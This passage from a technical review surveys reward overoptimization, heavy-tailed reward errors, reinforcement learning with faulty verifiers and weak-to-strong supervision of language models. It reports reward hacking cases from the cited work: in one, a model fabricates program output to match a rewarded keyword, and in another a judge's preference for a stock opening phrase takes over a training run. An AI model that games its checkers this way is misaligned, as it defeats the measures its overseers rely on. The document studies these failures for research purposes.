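In the middle case, the error falls to 0.42 at six answers and then climbs back to 1. The correct answer lies between the generator's mean and the reward's target, so the chosen answer passes it while moving from the mean to the target as the number of answers grows. In the last column, the generator is just as inaccurate but shares the reward's error. Selection then removes only the spread, and the error never falls below 1, because errors can cancel only if they differ, as with ensembles of supervisors.

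Halder and Pehlevan's formula for large k shows when such a dip occurs at T = 0. The error approaches its limit from below, which means that some finite number of answers is best, if

(r − y*)(r − m) > s²/2.

The left side is 2 in the middle case and 0 in the last one.

### The best temperature and the best reward

Raising the temperature, like limiting the number of answers, keeps the chosen answer from going all the way to the target. With unlimited answers, the chosen answer follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean is an average of m and r, with weights 1/s² and 2/T. In the middle case, the error is lowest at T = 1.2, where it is 0.44, close to the 0.42 that six answers give at T = 0.

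For finite k, Halder and Pehlevan derive approximate conditions from an expansion in s²/T. They use two quantities:

C₁ = s² + 2(m − y*)(m − r), C₂ = C₁ + (m − r)².

C₁ measures how well scores track accuracy among the generator's answers. If it is negative, gentle selection makes the error worse. If it is positive, a finite number of answers is best as long as T is below 6s²C₂/C₁, and above that temperature more answers always help. For k answers, the best temperature is about

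T = 4s² (1 − 2/k) C₂/C₁.

These formulas are accurate when the generator's mean is nearly right and the reward's target is far off. For a generator with no bias, a spread of 1 and a reward error of 3, the second formula gives a best temperature of 40 with unlimited answers, and the exact value is 34. But selection barely helps this generator, lowering its error only from 1 to 0.97. In the middle case of the table, where selection helps a lot, the formula gives 7.2 and the exact value is 1.2. So the existence of a best temperature is more certain than the formula for it.

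At any temperature above zero, the best reward differs from the truth. Soft selection leaves the average choice partway between m and r, so a target beyond the correct answer compensates for the generator's bias. The best target is

r = y* + [k/(k − 2)] · (T/2s²) · (y* − m).

With unlimited answers, T = 2 and a generator mean of 0, the best target is 2, which is the target of the wrong reward in the table. It gives an error of 0.5, while a reward with the correct target gives 0.75. A designer who picks the reward model with the most accurate scores may therefore not get the most accurate answers. The designer would need to know the generator's bias to choose a target with this formula.

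### How fast errors fall with a perfect reward

If the reward is perfect and T = 0, the error falls as 1/k². Near the correct answer, the generator's answers have a roughly constant density p, so the nearest of k answers is typically about 1/(2pk) away, and its mean squared distance is 1/(2p²k²). For a Gaussian generator this becomes

error ≈ (πs²/k²) · e^((m − y*)²/s²).

Doubling the number of answers k cuts the error to a quarter, but the error grows exponentially with the square of the generator's bias. If the generator's answers have spread s and their mean is 3s from the truth, it needs about 90 times as many answers as an unbiased generator to reach the same error. The error averaged over inputs falls as 1/k² only if the mean squared bias is below half of s². Above that, the inputs with the largest bias dominate the average and the error falls more slowly.

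Halder and Pehlevan use the law to compare extra answers with extra training data. With a perfect reward and a generator that already has ample data, extra answers reduce the error much faster than extra data does. This advantage shrinks as the task gets noisier. It also depends on the reward, because no number of answers can bring the error to zero if the reward's target is wrong.

### Tests with language-model judges

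Halder and Pehlevan tested these predictions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Several models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote step-by-step solutions. Two other models judged the solutions. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general language model, was prompted to give a score from 0 to 10, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B specializes in checking each step of a solution.

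With the Mistral judge, both the number of answers and the temperature had a best value. A more detailed prompt made the judge more accurate, which lowered the best temperature and left the best number of answers roughly unchanged, as in the solvable model. With the step-checking judge, the error kept falling almost steadily as the number of answers grew. Llama's accuracy rose from 77% to 87% with this judge, but by only about one point with the weaker Mistral judge, even at the best number of answers.

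The researchers call these results qualitative validations. With the step-checking judge, the error fell as a power law, but more slowly than 1/k². They explain this with a more general formula. If the density of answers near the truth falls to zero as a power β of the distance, the error falls as k^(−2/(1+β)). Since β can take whatever value fits, the match is weak evidence for the theory. Answers to maths problems are also either right or wrong, so they have no direct equivalent of a reward target slightly to one side of the truth.

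### Measured overoptimization

Researchers had measured the rise and fall in language models before anyone solved this model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the true score, given by the 6-billion-parameter model.

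They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are fitted constants. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization before the true score fell.

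For best-of-n, the fitted curve declines slowly. If it peaks at n = 1,000, it returns to its starting value at about n = 50 billion. In the solvable example, performance peaks at six answers and most of the gain is gone by 100. In the long run, the fitted curve falls without limit, while the model's error levels off at the reward's squared error. The best-of-n measurements only reach a KL divergence of about 10, so they cannot show what happens far beyond that.

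Gao and colleagues also explain why ordinary random noise cannot cause the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent Gaussian noise. The expected true score of an answer then rises in proportion to its proxy score, with slope

(variance of true score) / (variance of true score + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. Some of the selection effort is wasted on noise, but this never lowers the expected quality of the answer. The researchers attribute most of the decline to systematic errors outside the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, and selection then favours answers so long that the pattern fails.

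Retraining the proxy on new answers should reduce such errors. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, adds βd ln k to the final true score. As with moving supervisors, this gain requires continued information about the truth.

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preferences. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits these models' win rates as judged by GPT-4, although a quadratic curve in d fits about equally well.

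### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true scores of possible answers are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than

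σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question.

The bound has two parts. Shifting a distribution by a KL divergence of K can raise the average of a Gaussian score by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Nothing is known about the rest, so the best one can do is pick the highest-scoring of those 2pM, whose score is about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above average. A KL budget much larger than ln(pM) therefore brings no further guaranteed gain and risks overoptimization. Extra data help only slowly, since doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

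In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192, grew in line with √(ln M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variance. It fitted significantly better than ln M for the two larger proxies, but only slightly better for the smallest.

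Aouad and colleagues then drew each label at random, with probabilities set by the difference in true score, and this changed 33.6% of the labels. The same scaling law still fit, though slightly less well. These errors are random, so a proxy can average them out. The experiment did not test systematic errors.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Random errors in the scores themselves do not average out, and the harm they do depends on how often extreme errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compare light-tailed errors with heavy-tailed ones, for which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They model the proxy score as the true score plus an independent error and select answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true score of the selected answers grows without limit if the errors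 have sufficiently light tails and the true score has no upper bound. If the errors have heavy tails and the true score has much lighter ones, the expected true score returns to the average over all answers.

A reward model's score is the true score plus an error. When this sum is very large, both parts are usually large if both are light-tailed, but usually only the error is large if the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the true scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and we pick the answer with the highest reward model score out of 10,000. If the errors are also Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the chosen answer's true score is about 2.7 above average. If instead the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², the largest error is typically around 100, far larger than any difference in true scores, so the chosen answer's true score is about average.

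So heavy tails can undo the gain from selection even when errors are independent of quality. The Gaussian argument of Gao and colleagues rules out this loss. The end point also differs from Halder and Pehlevan's, where the reward has one fixed target per input and the final error depends on how far that target is from the truth. Independent heavy-tailed errors provide no such target, and the quality of the selected answer returns to the generator's average.

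A limit on KL divergence does not prevent this kind of failure. In the same example, the chance of an error above 10,000 is one in 100 million. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds more than 10 to a model's average proxy score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. The model's true quality hardly changes, because 99.9% of its answers are the same as before.

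In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. In this example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6. They also show that best-of-n is safer than general optimization under a KL limit. If the chance of a score above x falls roughly as e^(−x^θ), the average proxy score grows at most as (ln n)^(1/θ), even for heavy tails (θ below 1). This bound limits how inflated the proxy score can get but does not guarantee that true quality improves, so it is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' result.

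It is uncertain whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, and found that using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the errors are probably not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

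### Pessimistic selection

One remedy is to distrust high scores on unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's predictions are worse on unusual answers, so their method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score before choosing an answer.

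They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and at 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best, at 512 | MATH-500: best, at 512 | BigBench-Hard: best, at 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Prediction error only | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
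| Both combined | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

The first row shows overoptimization measured against correct answers rather than another model's score. Pessimism prevents most of the decline on GSM8K. But on the other two benchmarks, choosing the answer with the lowest prediction error worked better than combining that error with the reward model's score. The small network had trained only on GSM8K problems, and the reward model's score apparently did more harm than good outside them. The features still matter, because predicting a random network's features gave at most 78.7% on GSM8K.

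In Halder and Pehlevan's model, we can calculate what such a penalty does. Let the penalty be λ(y − m)², which grows as an answer gets further from the generator's mean. Adding it to the reward moves the target from r to

(r + λm) / (1 + λ).

Suppose the correct answer is 1, the generator mean is 0 and the reward target is 2. A penalty of λ = 1 moves the target to 1, so unlimited selection has no error. If the reward target is already correct at 1, the same penalty moves it to 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.25. If the generator mean and the reward target are both 2, the penalty changes nothing. This pessimism therefore corrects rewards that favour unusual wrong answers, but it can hurt good rewards and doesn't protect against mistakes that the generator also tends to make.

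The right penalty strength depends on how reliable the reward is, and measuring that usually requires some correct labels. Yu and colleagues prove that in a linear model, under strong assumptions, their method beats plain best-of-N by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(ln N). A 2025 method by Huang and colleagues instead limits how far the whole distribution of chosen answers can drift. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, including good ones. A penalty on prediction error is more selective, but it can catch a heavy-tailed reward error only if the small network's prediction error is also high for that answer.

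## Reinforcement learning from a checker that makes mistakes

Unlike best-of-k selection, reinforcement learning changes the model, so wrong answers that earn a reward can become more common during training. Developers often train language models this way on tasks that a program can check, for instance with unit tests for code or an answer key for maths. These checkers reject some right answers (false negatives) and pass some wrong ones (false positives).

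In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether such errors only slow training or also change where it ends. They use a bandit model, in which the language model faces one problem and chooses among a few kinds of answer. The bandit model has no teacher network, inputs or weight vectors, but the method is still close to the physics of online learning. It replaces many small random updates with a deterministic equation for one average quantity, which physicists call a mean-field description.

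### How the share of wrong answers changes

Let p be the probability that the model answers the problem wrongly. The checker passes a right answer with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). Their difference is

J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect checker has J = 1, and a checker that ignores correctness has J = 0. If wrong answers pass more often than right ones, J is negative.

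The training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of answers and gives each one a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. It then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

In a large group the mean reward is q = TPR − Jp, and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantages are therefore

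right answer: (TPR − q)/σ = Jp/σ

wrong answer: (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ.

Now write p as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where training changes z. As z rises, the log-probability of a wrong answer rises at a rate of 1 − p, and that of a right answer falls at a rate of p. Multiplying each rate by the advantage and by how often that kind of answer occurs gives

dz/dt = η [−p(1 − p)² J/σ − p²(1 − p) J/σ] = −η (J/σ) p(1 − p),

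where η is the learning rate. Since p changes by p(1 − p) times the change in z,

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]².

J is the only term on the right-hand side that can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of change. The share of wrong answers falls towards 0 if J is positive, rises towards 1 if J is negative, and doesn't change on average if J is zero. If the model always gets a problem wrong, it keeps getting it wrong, because training has no right answers to reinforce.

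### How much noise slows training

Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that at J = 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps as it would without noise. Solving their equation shows that the slowdown grows as the model improves. If both error rates are 25%, the model needs 2.4 times as many steps to get from 50% wrong to 10% wrong, and 5.8 times as many to get from 10% to 1%.

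The division by σ causes this. With a perfect checker, rewards become almost identical once errors are rare, so σ shrinks and the division amplifies the few differences that remain. False negatives keep the rewards varied, which stops the amplification. The share of wrong answers then falls as 1/t, compared with 1/t² for a perfect checker, so noise lowers accuracy if the number of steps is fixed. In the time that training with a perfect checker takes to reduce the share of wrong answers from 50% to 1%, training with the noisy one reduces it only to 6%.

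Training settles at a different error rate if it includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as it often does. If the model starts with a 50% error rate and the penalty's weight is a twentieth of the learning rate, the error rate settles at about 3% with the perfect checker and 11% with the noisy one.

### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They flipped the unit tests' results at random, left out the penalty, and trained the model for 1,410 steps, five times per setting. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

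| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The threshold at J = 0 is clear. The claim about where training ends up is untested, because the runs stopped while the models trained with the noisy checker were still behind, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where those models would have finished.

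At J = 0.3, false negatives did less harm than false positives. Rad and colleagues link this to the different rates late in training, but those rates favour a checker without false negatives. A difference in speed early in training is a likelier reason. If 87% of answers to a problem are wrong, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so at the same J the model moves 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives.

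Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also found, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, that models tolerate random flips well. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and reversed the test results of a whole group of answers with probability f. Average scores late in training were within one point of the noise-free result at flip rates up to 20%, about two points below it at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. Reversing a group's results reverses the sign of all its advantages, which multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2f. Random flips slow a Hebbian student by the same factor.

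The J rule has exceptions even for random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although J was 0.4. In another, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, although J was zero. That gain largely vanished on newer problems and did not carry over to other model families. Researchers still disagree about its cause, but one possible explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark in pretraining.

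Real checkers' errors are also not independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors on answers to the same problem, though differences in problem difficulty may explain part of it. Correlation alone does not necessarily do much harm. In the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, reversing the verdicts on whole groups of answers at a rate of 10% appeared to do less harm than reversing individual verdicts at the same rate. But they drew new errors each time a problem recurred, whereas a faulty answer key is wrong about the same problem every time.

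### When the checker is wrong about particular problems

The equation describes a single problem. Rad and colleagues used the same flip rates for every problem, so each problem's J equalled the average. Suppose instead that J is 0.7 on 80% of problems and −0.3 on the rest. If the model learns each problem separately, it ends up wrong on the 20% where J is negative, and further training entrenches those errors, even though the average J of 0.5 suggests slower progress towards perfect accuracy.

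Language models do carry over some of what they learn from one problem to another. As a rough test, let a share s of the signal on each problem be the average signal over all problems, and let the rest be the problem's own. At first, when the model is about equally accurate on all of them, the misjudged problems improve only if

0.5s − 0.3(1 − s) > 0,

which requires s to be above 0.375. This help also fades with time. Once the model has solved the other problems, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for them and they contribute almost nothing to the average.

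A wrong answer key makes J negative, because right answers never match it and some wrong ones do. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems whose keys were wrong answers from the same model. Earlier work with this data had found little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct. After they removed those, accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower than with correct keys. The drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with only wrong ones. They stopped training after three passes through the data because accuracy was no longer improving, which is evidence that wrong keys do more than slow learning.

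The results do not follow the J rule either. With only wrong keys, J is negative on any problem where the model sometimes gives the key's answer, so the rule predicts that accuracy will collapse. Instead, accuracy was similar to that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. This may be because accuracy was measured on new problems, and training on a wrong key for one problem probably has little effect on the model's answers to others.

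### A reward that is too easy to earn

*The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) solved an earlier model of learning from rewards that does have a teacher network. The teacher is a perceptron that serves as the truth, defining the right choice in each of the T two-way decisions that make up an episode. The student, also a perceptron, never sees the right choices. If at least n of its T decisions were right, it earns a reward at the end of the episode and then applies the Hebb rule with its own decisions as the labels. Differential equations for two order parameters describe the student's progress, and its overlap R with the truth again determines its error.

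If n is below T, the reward has systematic false positives, because it also goes to episodes that contain mistakes. We can define J for a single decision as the chance of a reward if that decision is right minus the chance if it is wrong. The decision makes a difference only when exactly n − 1 of the others are right. If the student gets each decision right with probability P, then

J = C(T − 1, n − 1) · P^(n−1) · (1 − P)^(T−n),

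where C(T − 1, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 decisions out of T − 1. In the equations of Patel and colleagues, the term that raises the overlap is proportional to this J times 1 − R². For episodes of 13 decisions, J takes these values:

| Share of decisions right | Reward needs all 13 | Reward needs 10 | Reward needs 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
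| 95% | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |

Beginners get almost no learning signal from a strict reward, and good students get almost none from a lax one. Because J never becomes negative, the student stalls rather than collapses. Simulations by Patel and colleagues in 900 dimensions show this trade-off between early speed and later accuracy. They also found it in the video game Bossfight, where agents with one life learned more slowly than agents with four but ended up playing better.

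Penalizing failed episodes gets the student through the slow early phase faster. But if the penalty is too large, a second stable state with poor accuracy appears, and a student that starts from random weights usually ends up there.

### False positives that a model can learn to produce

The bandit equation treats all wrong answers alike, but a real checker may always pass a particular wrong answer. Suppose a model writes the right program in 20% of attempts, a buggy program that always passes in 30%, and a program that always fails in 50%. A wrong program passes with probability 30/80, so J is about 0.63. If J stayed constant, accuracy would rise to 100%.

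But the right program and the buggy one earn identical rewards. Rad and colleagues prove that among equally rewarded answers, the one that is most common at the start eventually takes all the probability, because common answers get more reinforcement. For this example, their equations predict that accuracy rises from 20% to 28% as the failing program disappears, then drops to 17% by the time 99% of programs pass, and continues towards zero. J is still 0.2 when the decline begins. The sign of J therefore predicts whether accuracy rises or falls only if all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

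In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors by training OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to add long decimal numbers. Training with a perfect checker raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. They compared this with checkers that made one type of error at a time. Moderate random flips in the checker's verdicts mainly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives also mainly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid them. For example, Qwen switched to Chinese when the checker rejected every answer in English.

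Systematic false positives did lasting damage. One checker accepted answers close to the right one as well as the right one itself. Within about 50 steps it was passing nearly all wrong answers, and learning stalled, much as it does for the perceptron with a lax reward. Other checkers passed any answer that contained a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. The model mostly kept reasoning correctly when it only had to add "Certainly" at the start, but when the word was "python" it wrote code and made up the output.

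Egashira and colleagues found that how often the model used a phrase before training, and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average, largely predicted the outcome. The initial error rate predicted it poorly. When they accepted near-misses on only one side of the right answer, fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the final results were worse. With a perfect checker in every tenth step, training that would have stalled was only delayed, but preventing the collapse took a perfect checker in every second step.

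Models find such loopholes in real checkers too. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a language-model judge accepted stock opening phrases and 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

### Test suites with natural leaks

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in a widely used test suite, unlike the ones Egashira and colleagues planted. The original MBPP tasks have about three tests each. An extended version adds about 105 per task, which catch many bugs that the originals miss. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests or the additional ones as the reward. Zhang ran each setup five times and kept everything else the same. The preregistered main analysis counted a loss of less than 1.5 points as harmless.

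Training with the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points compared with the additional tests, but had no detectable effect on ability. On 292 other tasks, the model trained with the leaky tests scored 0.20 points lower than the one trained with the additional tests, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 on the difference.

The false positives were concentrated in a minority of tasks. Before training the model, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from it and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the additional ones. This share predicted where false positives would earn rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives and classified about 48% as real bugs. Many of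 the rest failed because of faulty additional tests or disputed conventions. False positives were also concentrated in a minority of tasks for two other small models.

Rewarded false positives did not become more common during training, even in an extension to 800 steps. In the three-program example, the bug that can take over is a single program that keeps gaining probability. In the largest persistent group of bugs that Zhang examined, all 55 programs were different, which may have kept any one of them from taking over. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, so training seems to have preserved existing errors rather than taught new ones.

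Leaky tests may still have done some harm that the average does not show. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the model trained with the additional tests scored 1.6 points higher than the one trained with the leaky tests, but Zhang had not planned this comparison, and the other two models did not clearly show the same difference. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find loopholes that these did not. Because the rewarded false positives are concentrated, fixing only the 18 leakiest test suites would remove about half of them.

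## Language-model experiments with weak supervisors

Most language-model tests of weak supervision use a small frozen model as the supervisor. This makes them closer to the teacher-student setup than the checker experiments, where a model learned from verdicts on its own answers. Burns and colleagues ran the first large set of these weak-supervisor tests at OpenAI in 2023, and much of the later work follows their design.

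### The original experiment

The supervisors and students were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the supervisor on correct labels and then had it label a second set of examples for the student.

The language tasks were 22 public benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all turned into yes/no questions. In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game and had to give the best next move. The reward-modelling task used data from ChatGPT's development. The model saw two replies to a user and had to predict which one a human rater preferred.

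| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises with the size of the supervisor and of the student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Rises with the supervisor's size, falls with the student's |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1 | Almost never above 0.2, even for small gaps |

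Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the margin varied widely between tasks. Burns and colleagues could not explain why the results were so much worse for reward modelling than for the language benchmarks.

PGR compares the student with its supervisor and doesn't account for how good the student was before fine-tuning, so a positive PGR doesn't mean that the weak labels improved the student. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. The GPT-4 family was pretrained on many chess games, so the model could already play fairly well.

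### A loss that lets the student disagree

The largest improvement on the language benchmarks came from an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the student's own current answer into its training target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's answer.

The weak label is the supervisor's probability of "yes", and the student's answer is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The weight α rises from zero during the first fifth of training and then stays at 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 while one of the largest students answers "no". The plain target is 0.9, but once α reaches 0.75 the mixed target is 0.225, so training on this example reinforces the student's "no".

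With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it performed slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that the loss reinforces the student's initial predictions, right or wrong, and smaller students start with more wrong ones.

In the two-feature model of a pretrained student, which learns the truth before the supervisor's mistake, the outcome depends on when α reaches 0.75. If the student still follows the truth T at that point, its output settles at 0.75T + 0.25M, where M is the supervisor's answer, and it stays right on every input. If the student has already switched to the mistake, the target is M and the student never recovers.

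The method also requires a task with few possible answers and a known balance between them, because the researchers set the cutoff between "yes" and "no" so that half of each batch counted as "yes". They did this to stop the student from drifting towards one answer.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

In reward modelling, students saw each example only once, so they had little chance to memorize individual labels. But when the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy against the true labels often rose at first, then fell well before the end of the single pass, because the students were learning patterns in the supervisor's errors. When the gap was small, accuracy typically rose throughout.

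Burns and colleagues measured how much is lost by choosing a stopping point without the true labels. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best point according to the true labels gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end and about 0.10 higher than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was best, so weak-label stopping captured only about a third of the possible gain. In the random-feature example, the distance from the weak labels was enough to find a good stopping time, but that example had two clearly separate learning speeds. The confidence loss made the choice of stopping point matter less. For large gaps between supervisor and student, true-label stopping beat weak-label stopping by 0.15 without the confidence loss and by only about 0.05 with it.

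The researchers also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. On yes/no questions, the student's gain in accuracy over the supervisor is the share of questions where it corrects a supervisor's mistake, minus the share where it gets wrong what the supervisor got right. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, and the student repeats 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The student is then right on 78.5% of questions and agrees with the supervisor on 84.5%. A perfect student would agree on only 70%. In the experiments with plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which shows that students copied many of the supervisor's mistakes.

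With the confidence loss, the student's agreement with the supervisor fell below the student's own accuracy in a few settings. On a yes/no task, this happens exactly when the student copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them and trained on the same labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. The solvable models can produce this result if the truth is easier for a large student to learn than the mistakes are. When the mistakes are easy to learn, larger students can instead copy more of them, and experiments with artificial errors test this case directly.

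A student can also learn more than its answers show. On some of the language benchmarks, a linear probe trained on the original model with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, and full fine-tuning with correct labels averaged 82%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, accuracy was 78%, noticeably higher than that of the student trained on weak labels alone. Weak supervision had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even on questions where the student gave its supervisor's wrong answer.

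### Changes that helped little or only in places

Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without preference labels, raised PGR in reward modelling by 0.1 to 0.2. The ceiling model received the same extra training. The text included replies from people and stronger models, so it may have taught the student more than a weak supervisor could supply. The method gave a PGR of 0.3 to 0.4 when true labels were also used to decide when to stop training.

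Burns and colleagues also tried stronger weight decay, limits on how much fine-tuning could change each layer, and a moving average of the student's weights. None gave a significant improvement. We would expect the moving-average result from the online-learning models, because the supervisor was frozen and its errors did not change over time. The weight-decay result is more surprising, since a penalty helps in several of the linear models. The researchers did not tune these methods fully, and they suspect that regularization matters more when the student can fit its weak labels well.

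Another simple idea was to train only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. It helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.

### What the design can and cannot show

The experiment shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without being given a correct label during fine-tuning. It is less clear whether the same would happen under human supervision, because people's mistakes may differ from those of small language models. A model trained on large amounts of human writing has also been trained much more to predict human errors than to predict those of another model. If this makes human errors easier to copy, the results overstate how well a student would do with human labels.

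The student may also have seen the tasks during pretraining. Simple science questions like those in the benchmarks are common online, often with correct answers, so the student may have needed little more than a hint about which task to perform. A superhuman model's training text might contain no such examples for its best abilities.

To rule out this kind of leak, Burns and colleagues ran a test on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the student was a linear classifier on top of DINO, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. The supervisor classified 56.6% of images correctly, the student 64.2%, and the ceiling 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 0.42. Jeon and colleagues later used the same pair of models and got accuracies that correspond to a PGR of about 0.61. So weak supervision can work even when the pretraining data doesn't contain the answers, though the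 exact PGR depends on details of training.

For the main plain fine-tuning results, the researchers did not use true labels to decide when to stop training. They stopped the language students based on agreement with the weak labels and trained the chess and reward-modelling students to the end. The highest reward-modelling figures, however, relied on true labels. The researchers also checked their methods against true labels many times during development, but held out the largest model and about half of the language benchmarks until late in the project.

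Another test replaced weak labels with correct labels on easy examples only. Chess models trained on easy puzzles improved on the average puzzle, but on hard puzzles they did the same as the untrained model or slightly worse. Correct labels are therefore not always enough if the supervisor can label only the easy cases.

### Replications on open models

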